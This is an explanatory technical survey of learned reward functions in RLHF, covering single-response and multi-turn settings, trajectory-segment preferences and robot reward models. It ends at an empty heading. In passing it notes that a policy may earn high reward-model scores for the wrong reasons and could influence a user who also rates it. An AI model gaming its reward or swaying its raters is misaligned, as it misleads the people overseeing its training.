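# Learned reward functions for multi-turn interaction in reinforcement learning from human feedback

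## From judging one response to judging an interaction

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. People compare samples of the system's behaviour, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The system then trains to score well on the reward model. Developers of chat assistants have mostly used reward models that score one reply to one prompt.

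Many tasks that people give language models take more than one reply. A tutor explains, hears where the student went wrong, and explains again. A coding agent runs the tests, reads the error message, and edits the file again. In such tasks, every output affects what the system sees next, and the quality of an early step may become clear only at the end. The mathematics of multi-step problems also covers single replies, which are problems with one step, so it makes sense to begin with the general case.

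### The decision process

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The standard way to describe a task is as a Markov decision process. At each step $t$, the task is in a state $s_t$, which contains the information that determines how the environment will respond to an action. The environment is whatever the system interacts with, such as a user, a software tool or a physics simulator. The system chooses an action $a_t$ using a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then moves to a new state with transition probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the system receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The number of steps in an episode,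 $T$, is called the horizon.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the parts of a reinforcement learning problem with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the action turns the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat influences the next temperature but doesn't control how fast the room warms.

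A full sequence of states and actions in one episode is a trajectory, written $\tau$. Its probability is a product:

$$\Pr(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \cdot \pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\, p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0) \cdot \pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\, p(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \cdots$$

where $\rho_0$ gives the odds of each starting state. Training can change only the $\pi$ factors. The $p$ factors belong to the environment, and when the environment is a human user nobody knows what they are.

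Three quantities recur in everything that follows, and *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a paper on training robot-control models, defines them compactly. The **return** is the sum of rewards from step $t$ onward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is short for $r(s_t, a_t)$, and in an episode with a finite horizon the sum stops at the last step. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1. A reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and by about 0.90 when $\gamma = 0.99$. When $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

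The **value** of a state is the return that a given policy can expect from there:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_t \mid s_t = s]$$

The **advantage** of an action is how much better or worse it is than the policy's average from the same state:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

Here $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

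Suppose a support assistant receives a vague complaint. It can answer at once, which solves the problem half the time, or ask a clarifying question first, which leads to a solution 80% of the time. The only reward is 1 at the end if the problem is solved, with no discounting. A policy that picks either option with equal probability has value 0.65 in this state, so the advantage is +0.15 for asking and −0.15 for answering. The *optimal advantage*, measured against the best possible policy, which always asks, is 0 for asking and −0.3 for answering. With $\gamma = 0$, the benefit of asking would vanish because the question itself earns no reward.

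### How chat models learn from compared responses

The best-known recipe for chat models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. According to the RLHF Book, OpenAI later announced that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection. InstructGPT's developers first fine-tuned a pretrained language model on example answers from human writers, using about 13,000 prompts. They then used a set of 33,000 prompts to collect rankings, with labellers ranking between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

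*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in early experiments, people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

To turn choices into scores, the recipe relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how likely a person is to prefer one option to another. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$:

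$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73% for the higher-scoring response, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

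The reward model $r_\theta$ is itself a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

over pairs with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$. A pair where the winner already leads by two points contributes about 0.13 to this loss. If the loser leads by two points instead, the contribution is about 2.13, so the correction falls mostly on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

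The formula uses only differences in score, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no prediction. The data therefore cannot determine the zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations average zero. For single responses the ambiguity is harmless, because shifting the scores of all candidate replies to a prompt equally does not change their ranking.

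Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some of these labellers' choices predicted the choices of the others with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. This accuracy is close to the limit set by noise in human judgement, but a policy could still find many responses that score well for the wrong reasons.

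This is one reason for the last ingredient, a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, the policy trains on the reward model's score minus a charge for drift:

$$r_{\text{train}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

A response that the new policy produces ten times as often as the reference model costs $2.3\beta$. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the penalty equals $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a lecture from the course that accompanies the textbook, writes out the policy that would maximise this objective exactly:

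$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The ideal result is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards high-scoring responses. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$. A response that the reference model would never produce stays at probability zero whatever its score.

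Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied and within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the goal, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Why this is a bandit problem

Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as "a bandit environment which presents a random customer prompt". The policy responds, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends. The term "bandit" comes from the slot machine, where a player pulls a lever, collects the payout and faces the same choice again. The set-up is a decision process with horizon 1, in which the state is the prompt and the action is the entire reply, as *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains.

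When each response is judged on its own, the next prompt comes from a dataset, and the reply can't affect it. The return is therefore the one reward, the value of a prompt is the policy's average reward on it, and the advantage of a reply is its reward minus that average. There are no later rewards to discount, and Lambert notes that implementations usually set the discount factor to 1. Counting every token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action would not introduce an environment that responds to the policy, because the only thing that happens between tokens is that the last one is added to the text.

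Prompts that contain earlier conversation do not change this either. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn work since extended to April 2026, distinguishes static settings, where the model adds one turn to a fixed transcript, from interactive ones, where the model's reply influences what comes next. Training can therefore remain a bandit problem however many recorded dialogues it uses.

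### One response and many turns side by side

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares single-response preference training with agent training, element by element. The last row of the table below follows this formal comparison, and the other rows show the differences that matter most for a learned reward.

| | Single response | Interaction |
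|---|---|---|
| Who produces the next input | A dataset of prompts | A user, tool or simulator reacting to the policy |
| Actions that share one judgement | One reply | Possibly every turn in the episode |
| What depends on the policy | The replies | The replies and the situations in which they occur |
| Training objective, before any drift penalty | $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$ | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]$ |

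When the environment produces the next input, an evaluator can no longer judge a turn's quality from the turn alone. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, use the clarifying question as their example. People usually want a chatbot to answer directly, but a chatbot without enough information may do better to ask. A rater cannot tell which was right without seeing the user's reply and how the chatbot used it. They also mention a seller whose opening price looks too high on its own but sensible as part of a bargaining strategy.

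Having people judge whole conversations helps them assess strategy, but it also makes their judgments depend partly on luck, because two conversations under the same policy can end differently when the users behave differently. When a person prefers one unfinished conversation to another, it is also unclear whether they are responding to what has happened so far or to where the conversation seems to be heading. And if the user is also the rater, the policy can influence them before they give the rating.

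A single judgement of many actions gives too little information to show how much each one contributed. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) trains agents that call tools and write code, and rewards them only at the end of an episode, for completing the task. If an agent fails after twenty turns, we can't tell from that result alone whether turn 3 or turn 19 caused the failure. A similar problem arises when a reward function is learned from judgements of whole episodes. In a three-turn episode with no discounting, rewards of 1, 0 and 0 add up to the same return as 0, 0 and 1, so a judgement of the total can't distinguish them, although they credit different turns. Comparisons of whole episodes can therefore leave undetermined how reward is divided among turns, as well as the harmless constant from the single-response case.

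Even with fixed prompts, the data depend partly on the policy, because training changes the replies. A reward model trained on old replies must then score new ones. In text summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times on fresh comparisons as the policy changed. On one of their datasets, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's text. For simpler tasks of continuing text in a given style, fresh data made no visible difference.

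In an interaction, changing the policy also changes the prompts it receives. A policy that asks more questions will receive users' answers to them, which may not appear in the comparison data. The drift penalty extends to this case. The environment's factors cancel in the ratio of a trajectory's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, leaving a sum of per-turn divergences, as Shani and colleagues prove. But the sum grows with the number of turns. A drift of 0.5 per turn, modest for one reply, adds up to 10 over twenty turns, and by then the policy typically produces trajectories that are thousands of times less likely under the reference policy than under the new one. Only new judgements can show whether the reward model's scores are still meaningful for those trajectories.

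### From robots to chat and back to many steps

RLHF began with many-step problems in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used it to train simulated robots and Atari players. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019 and shortened the episode to a single piece of text, a form that InstructGPT kept. Dialogue and tool use have since brought back longer episodes. The 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues treats the one-step problem as a "degenerate" case of the process that agents face. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt their policy to the feedback. Lambert's lecture describes current training runs for agents with trajectories of more than twenty turns.

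Many of these agents are rewarded only through automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, rather than through human judgement. According to Lambert, the developers of the recent models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 dropped the penalty for drifting from a reference model. His own group found that, for agents that work at a command line, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and it settled on no penalty ($\beta = 0$). Whether a given program passes its tests doesn't depend on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, but a learned reward model may become less accurate as the policy moves. These results are therefore weak evidence that the penalty can be safely dropped when the reward is learned from people's comparisons.

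## Learning a reward function from compared trajectory segments

A decision process has a reward for every step, but one step is usually too little for a person to judge. In the simulated robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, a step lasted between a fortieth and a tenth of a second, so a rater shown only one step would see a still image. They instead showed raters pairs of short clips and used the raters' choices to infer a reward for each step in the clips.

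Learning a reward function from comparisons is meant for tasks such as scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to express the goal in terms of a robot's sensors. Demonstrations don't help much when the robot's body is very unlike a human one. Scoring all of the behaviour by hand is also impractical, because deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

### Earlier work with trajectory preferences

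*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by robot swarms, where a designer may know what the group should do but not what to reward in each robot. The system demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks the demonstration against the best one so far, and the system updates its model of the expert's preferences before proposing another policy. The model scores a trajectory by weighting the share of time it spends in each of several clusters of sensor and motor readings. This amounts to averaging per-step rewards, with the same reward for all steps in a cluster. About two dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small test problems, one about driving an underpowered car up a hill and the other about cancer treatment.

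Akrour and colleagues' experts had to assess whole trajectories. In the same year, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, used short runs instead, usually ten steps long. An expert saw two runs from the same starting state and chose the one closer to the desired behaviour. The method inferred a hidden target policy from these choices by estimating how far each run differed from what that policy would have done. Using the same starting state makes the comparison fair, but it requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state. In the experiments, the expert was a program that already knew the target policy.

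Christiano and colleagues also compared short clips, but in their experiments the two clips generally began in different states, which makes a choice between them harder to interpret.

### From choices to rewards

At each step the system receives an observation $o_t$, which may reveal only part of the state, and takes an action $a_t$. A segment $\xi$ is a run of $k$ consecutive observation-action pairs from a trajectory. Christiano and colleagues call a person's preferences "generated by" a reward function $r$ if the person prefers one segment to another whenever its rewards add up to more:

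$$\xi^1 \succ \xi^2 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \sum_{t} r(o^1_t,a^1_t) > \sum_{t} r(o^2_t,a^2_t)$$

A segment's partial return is the sum of its rewards. If a known reward function generates the preferences, researchers can hide that function from the system, train on comparisons alone, and then use the function to measure the trained policy's total reward.

Real choices are less consistent than this, so the reward model $\hat r$ predicts a probability. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with partial returns in place of the scores of two replies:

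$$\hat P(\xi^1 \succ \xi^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

The modeled probability that a person prefers the first segment to the second is the logistic function of the first segment's partial return minus the second's. When the segment length $k$ is 1, the observation is a prompt and the action is a complete reply, this becomes the preference formula used for chat models.

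Raters can choose either clip, declare a tie, or answer that they can't compare the two. The training data record each answer as a pair of weights, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$. The preferred clip gets weight 1 and the other 0, a tie gives each clip one half, and pairs that the rater could not compare are left out. Training then minimises the cross-entropy, which extends the loss used for chat models to ties:

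$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\xi^1,\xi^2,\mu)} \Big[\mu(1)\log \hat P(\xi^1 \succ \xi^2) + \mu(2)\log \hat P(\xi^2 \succ \xi^1)\Big]$$

For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two partial returns are equal.

For example, a reward model assigns 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 to the three steps of one segment, and 0.9, −0.6 and 0.1 to the three steps of another. The partial returns are 0.6 and 0.4, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first segment is $\sigma(0.2)$, or about 0.55. If the rater does prefer it, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is −(1 − 0.55), or −0.45, in the first segment and +0.45 in the second. If the rewards could be adjusted independently, one update with a step size of 0.1 would raise each reward in the first segment by 0.045 and lower each reward in the second by the same amount.

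| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Partial return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred segment, before | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Preferred segment, after | 0.245 | 0.545 | −0.055 | 0.735 |
| Other segment, before | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Other segment, after | 0.855 | −0.645 | 0.055 | 0.265 |

The predicted probability rises to about 0.62. The choice doesn't show which step the rater liked, so the reward for every step in the preferred segment rises by the same amount, including the negative one. The highest of the six rewards, which is in the other segment, falls.

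The reward model can learn to tell good steps from bad ones only by combining many comparisons. Because it is a neural network, changing the reward at one step also changes the rewards of similar steps. A movement found mostly in winning clips gains reward, while the updates roughly cancel for a movement that appears equally often in winning and losing clips. This works only if the clips vary enough, because no number of comparisons can show which of two movements people wanted if the two always occur together.

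People also slip, and they do so even when one clip is plainly better. The logistic formula alone doesn't allow for this, because its predicted error rate falls towards zero as the difference in partial returns grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the rater answers at random 10% of the time:

$$\hat P_{\text{err}} = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

In the example, this lowers the probability from 0.550 to 0.545 and the push on each step from 0.45 to 0.41. The correction matters more when the rater picks a clip that the reward model scores much lower than the other. If the gap is six points, the push on each step without the error term is almost 1, the largest possible. With the error term it is about 0.04, because a rater mistake is then the more likely explanation.

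Wrong answers can still make learning much worse. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used simulated raters with one flaw each to test two algorithms, including a version of the 2017 method with a newer policy optimiser. Both often performed poorly when the rater gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Ties and skipped pairs caused much less trouble. On the hard task of walking on four legs, a rater who could declare ties or skip pairs in which neither clip showed much good behaviour was more useful than one who always picked the clip with the higher reward.

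### Acting, querying and fitting at the same time

The method of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes asynchronously. In the first, the policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise the sum of predicted rewards. The second takes pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person to compare. The third fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far and passes the updated model back to the first.

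Because the reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it, Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly from recent experience and had coped with changing rewards in earlier work. They also asked for comparisons more often at the start. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from a randomly initialised policy, and the rate of requests then fell roughly in proportion to the experience gathered. They kept some comparisons for later because the policy reaches new situations as it improves, and a reward model trained only on early clips did much worse.

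"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" averaged three reward models. Each was trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, so the three differed most where data were scarce. About 37% of the data was held back to check each model for overfitting. A penalty on large network weights was adjusted until the held-back error was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training error.

Before averaging the models' rewards, they shifted each model's rewards to have a mean of zero, because comparisons of equally long clips, like comparisons of replies, don't determine the zero point. They also scaled the rewards to a fixed spread, which keeps the size of the policy's updates steady as the reward model changes.

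The system also used the three models to choose which pairs of clips to compare. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so 700 choices carry less than 90 bytes, and it makes sense to avoid pairs whose outcome is easy to predict. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be. Later methods have moved in that direction, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists several that choose questions by expected information gain.

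Other researchers changed the start of the loop, when the policy is still acting at random and most clips show nothing worth comparing. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 extension that begins with human demonstrations. The policy first trains on the demonstrations, which are also added to the comparison data on the assumption that people always prefer them to the system's own attempts. PEBBLE, the other algorithm that Lee and colleagues tested, needs no demonstrations. It first trains the policy to reach as wide a range of states as possible, so that the first clips already differ from one another. It also stores all past experience and recomputes the rewards whenever the reward model changes, so the policy can reuse old data without learning from outdated rewards. PEBBLE did better than the 2017 method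 on most of the tasks, with the largest gains in robotic manipulation.

### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

Most of the 2017 experiments used tasks with a known reward function, which the researchers hid from the system. Contractors read a description of the task and compared clips one to two seconds long. In parallel runs, a program compared clips by their total hidden reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, including walking, hopping and swimming, a policy trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained directly on the true reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, it performed slightly better on average than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it was also higher for behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Depending on the task,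 people's answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. On the four-legged "Ant", however, they were better, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

The seven Atari games were harder and took 5,500 human comparisons each. With answers from the program, 3,300 comparisons were enough to match or nearly match training on the true score in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert, the policy came close but learned more slowly. In SpaceInvaders and Breakout, it improved substantially but didn't reach the same level. Human answers usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. In the racing game Enduro, training on human answers led to better play than training a comparable algorithm on the true score. Random exploration rarely gets the car past another, so the true score provides little feedback,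 but people also rewarded progress towards passing.

In Qbert, by contrast, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, while the one trained on the program's answers eventually came close to the performance of ordinary training. The reward model and training algorithm were the same in both cases, which suggests that the human answers caused the problem. Short clips of Qbert can be confusing, which Christiano and colleagues think may explain the result.

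The researchers also trained behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300 comparisons. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the results by watching.

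These experiments are good evidence that comparisons can convey a goal, but weaker evidence that people's preferences take the form of a sum of rewards. The program's answers were designed to have that form, and the contractors had detailed instructions that closely followed the hidden reward. For the hopping robot, they were told to look first at whether its centre moved to the right, and to break ties by how high it was. Each result with human feedback also comes from a single run, whereas the others are averages over three or five runs.

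### Clip length and labelling cost

Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so each experiment required between half an hour and five hours of human time. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 comparisons cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while computing cost roughly $25. The clips covered less than 1% of the system's experience. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had in earlier work on whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time.

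*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* found that longer clips give the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. A longer clip shows more behaviour and gives the rater more context, but the rater's single answer is spread over more steps. Single frames worked badly on the robot tasks, where matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons.

The best clip length therefore depends on how long people take to judge the clips. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on, so a slightly longer clip took almost no extra time. Beyond a certain length, the time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun, which in practice was about a second and a half.

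If a rater needs ten minutes to read two long conversations, 700 comparisons take almost 117 hours instead of less than one. Cutting the conversations into short excerpts would save time, but a rater may then face the same difficulty as in Qbert.

Christiano and colleagues tried fitting the reward model to each clip's true total reward instead of to comparisons, although this is more information than any rater could provide. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because reward sizes varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. In Atari, where they had clipped rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of data was consistently better.

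### What the definition covers and what it assumes

Computing the loss requires only the reward model's outputs for the observation-action pairs in the clips. It doesn't require listing the possible actions, summing over states, or knowing the environment's transition probabilities. Actions can therefore be continuous joint torques or button presses, and observations can be joint angles or screen images. Christiano and colleagues used the same loss for robots and games, with a small two-layer network for the robots and an image-processing network for the games. The loss can also be computed when the observations and actions are messages and tool calls.

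Although the definition covers every state space, some reward functions are harder to learn than others. The Atari games required almost eight times as many comparisons as the robot tasks, and their results were less consistent.

The definition also makes three assumptions about how a clip's quality depends on its steps. The most important is that the rewards add up. A sum can still express a preference for steady behavior over a mix of good and bad steps. For example, raters of a robot arm were told that spending half a clip near the target and half far away was worse than staying at a middle distance throughout. A sum can express this if the penalty grows faster than the distance. If the penalty is the squared distance, two steps at distance 1 have a total penalty of 2, while one step at distance 0 and one at distance 2 have a total penalty of 4.

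A sum of per-step rewards can't capture an effect of order that the observations don't show. For example, a kitchen robot might wash a knife and then cut bread in one clip, and do the reverse in another. If the observations don't record whether the knife is clean, both clips may contain the same observation-action pairs, in which case they must receive the same partial return. Order also matters a great deal in the backflip, but the robot's joint angles and speeds at any moment show how far along the flip it is, so a reward for each moment was enough.

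The formula also assumes that timing within a clip makes no difference, because it has no discount factor. The policy, however, was trained with a discount factor of 0.99 for the games and 0.995 for the robots. This mismatch is small over a 25-step Atari clip, where the last step still gets 79% of the weight of the first, but it would be large over hundreds of steps. People, by contrast, may give later steps more weight because they remember the end of a clip best. One of Lee and colleagues' simulated raters works this way, giving a step ten steps before the end about a third of the weight of the last one.

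Finally, the reward depends only on the current observation and action. Christiano and colleagues relaxed this for Atari, where the reward model saw the last four frames, and noted that a network with memory could take in the whole history. A history-dependent reward can express far more, including the order of washing and cutting. But the additivity assumption then hardly constrains anything, since the reward at the last step could equal the score for the entire clip, with the rewards at all other steps set to zero.

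Contractors were also told to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the system had got there. This brought their judgements closer to the formula, which compares clips by their summed rewards. Without these instructions, people might judge by something else, such as how promising the situation looks at the end.

### Comparisons in robotics in 2025 and 2026

Preference-based reward learning is still used for robots, sometimes in nearly its original form. *PB²* (2025) repeats the cycle of acting, querying and fitting until its feedback budget runs out, but trains several policies at once to make the clips more varied. According to *MAPL* (2026), recent projects often replace human raters with pretrained models, and have had more success with manipulation than with walking, where a robot has to satisfy several objectives together.

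People, too, find it hard to make a single overall choice when there are several objectives. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of a robot that has to move toast onto a plate. In one attempt it uses its gripper fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Raters name the qualities that matter, such as speed or care, and compare the two attempts on each, so they don't have to decide which is better overall. The reward model takes the name of a quality as an additional input and is fitted with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

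Raters in this study watched complete attempts, because clips from different stages of a long task are hard to compare. The reward for an attempt is still a sum over time, but in this history-dependent form each term depends on everything the robot has observed up to that point. A weakness of this form appeared when Torne and colleagues trained such a model on overall preferences alone. In an attempt at setting a table, the model gave a large burst of reward near the end, when the robot had not completed any major part of the task. The models trained on separate qualities gave reward around the relevant events, such as putting down a plate or a cup. This comparison rests on one example, but the result is what one would expect from the worked example, since an overall choice does not favour any particular moment.

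On four real-robot tasks, the policies trained on separate qualities beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 trials per method and task. The advantage over single overall preferences was less clear in one simulation. When both methods used the same number of comparisons to learn to rearrange objects, the success rates were 84% and 79%, a difference within the margin of error. For the toast task, raters made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of videos, about five per pair, and the time per judgement was roughly half that for single overall preferences.

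In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use comparisons on a much larger scale. They trained a general reward model on more than a million robot and human videos and generated the comparisons automatically. A successful attempt counts as better than a failed one, a video that matches the instruction as better than one of another task, and a video played forwards as better than one that runs partly backwards. All inputs have eight frames, so that the model can't use a video's length as a clue to its quality.

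In Robometer, one output of the network predicts directly which of two videos is better, instead of calculating the preference from summed rewards. Another output estimates how much of the task the robot has completed at each frame, and this estimate serves as the reward. The comparisons improve the reward only indirectly, through the parts of the network that both outputs share, but the effect was large. On new scenes, the rank correlation between the model's final scores and the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 when the comparisons also included failed attempts. In one real-robot task, training with this reward for at most 45 minutes raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for a competing reward model.

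Some robotics work called preference learning involves no comparisons. In Lin, Deng and colleagues' *How to Peel with a Knife* (2026), a robot arm peels fruit and vegetables, and one expert rates the results. The expert assigns the peel's thickness to one of six categories for every half second and scores the whole stroke for overall quality. The reward model learns to predict a weighted sum of the two at each step from the robot's sensor readings and continuous movements. Further training with this reward improved performance by up to 40%, in tests of five trials each. Direct scores had worked badly for the simulated robots of 2017, but the size of the rewards varied widely there. Here a written rubric and a single rater keep the scale fixed, and the half-second ratings provide information about timing that a comparison of two whole strokes would not.

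A reward model can rank complete attempts well and still give poor rewards at individual steps. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best models' final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones and filter out bad ones. But their moment-by-moment rewards followed how far the video had advanced more closely than the state of the task. Such a model may keep raising the reward after a robot has dropped the object it was carrying. This may not matter when choosing the better of two finished attempts, but a policy in training learns from the reward at every step.

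## States, actions and history in a conversation or a tool-use episode

Text has no equivalent of the clock that fixes the length of a step for a simulated robot, so the designers of a training system must decide whether one action is a token, a complete message or a tool call. The state is usually all the text so far. Each transition appends the policy's output and then the environment's reply, if there is one. These choices determine which text the drift penalty covers, where the reward goes and what information a reward model can use.

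### Tokens and turns

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat each token as an action. Their state contains the prompt and every token written so far, so within a single response the chosen token determines the next state. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that all the randomness comes from the policy.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, treat a whole turn as the action. Their models solve maths problems by writing code and reading the interpreter's output. If the policy writes $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and the interpreter returns the observation $o_t$, the next state is

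$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Suppose a user asks an assistant how warm it is in Oslo, and the assistant looks it up. In the table, each word, number, unit and punctuation mark is one token, and each of the policy's outputs ends with an invisible marker.

| Text | Written by | Turn level | Token level |
|---|---|---|---|
| How warm is it in Oslo? | User | First state $s_1$ | First state, 7 tokens |
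| weather(Oslo) | **Policy** | Action $a_1$ | Actions 1 to 5 |
| 4 °C | Weather tool | Observation $o_1$ | 2 tokens join the state, no action |
| It is 4 degrees. | **Policy** | Action $a_2$ | Actions 6 to 11 |

The policy controls 11 of the 20 tokens. After each of the first four actions, the next state is certain. The fifth action is the end marker, which completes the command and causes the tool to run. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that environments of this kind execute a command only once it is complete. The next state contains a temperature that the policy didn't write and couldn't have predicted with certainty. At the token level, state transitions in a tool-use episode are therefore deterministic within each turn but not between turns.

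An episode can be described with each token as an action or with each turn as an action. The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a five-token tool call has a probability of about 0.59 if the policy gives each token a probability of 0.9. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, prove that both descriptions assign the same return to every episode if there is no discounting. With discounting, the returns can differ greatly. If $\gamma = 0.99$ applies per turn, a reward one turn away keeps 99% of its weight. If it applies per token and the turn is 500 tokens long, the reward keeps less than 1%, which gives the policy an unintended incentive to write short turns. The usual choice of $\gamma = 1$ avoids this problem.

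The two descriptions give the same return, but the turn may be the more informative unit. Ren and colleagues examined a search agent's value estimates, which are running predictions of its final reward. In the median episode, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in these estimates. This result comes from a single training run, but it is to be expected if an agent's prospects change mainly when it commits to a search and sees the results.

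### Text that the policy does not write

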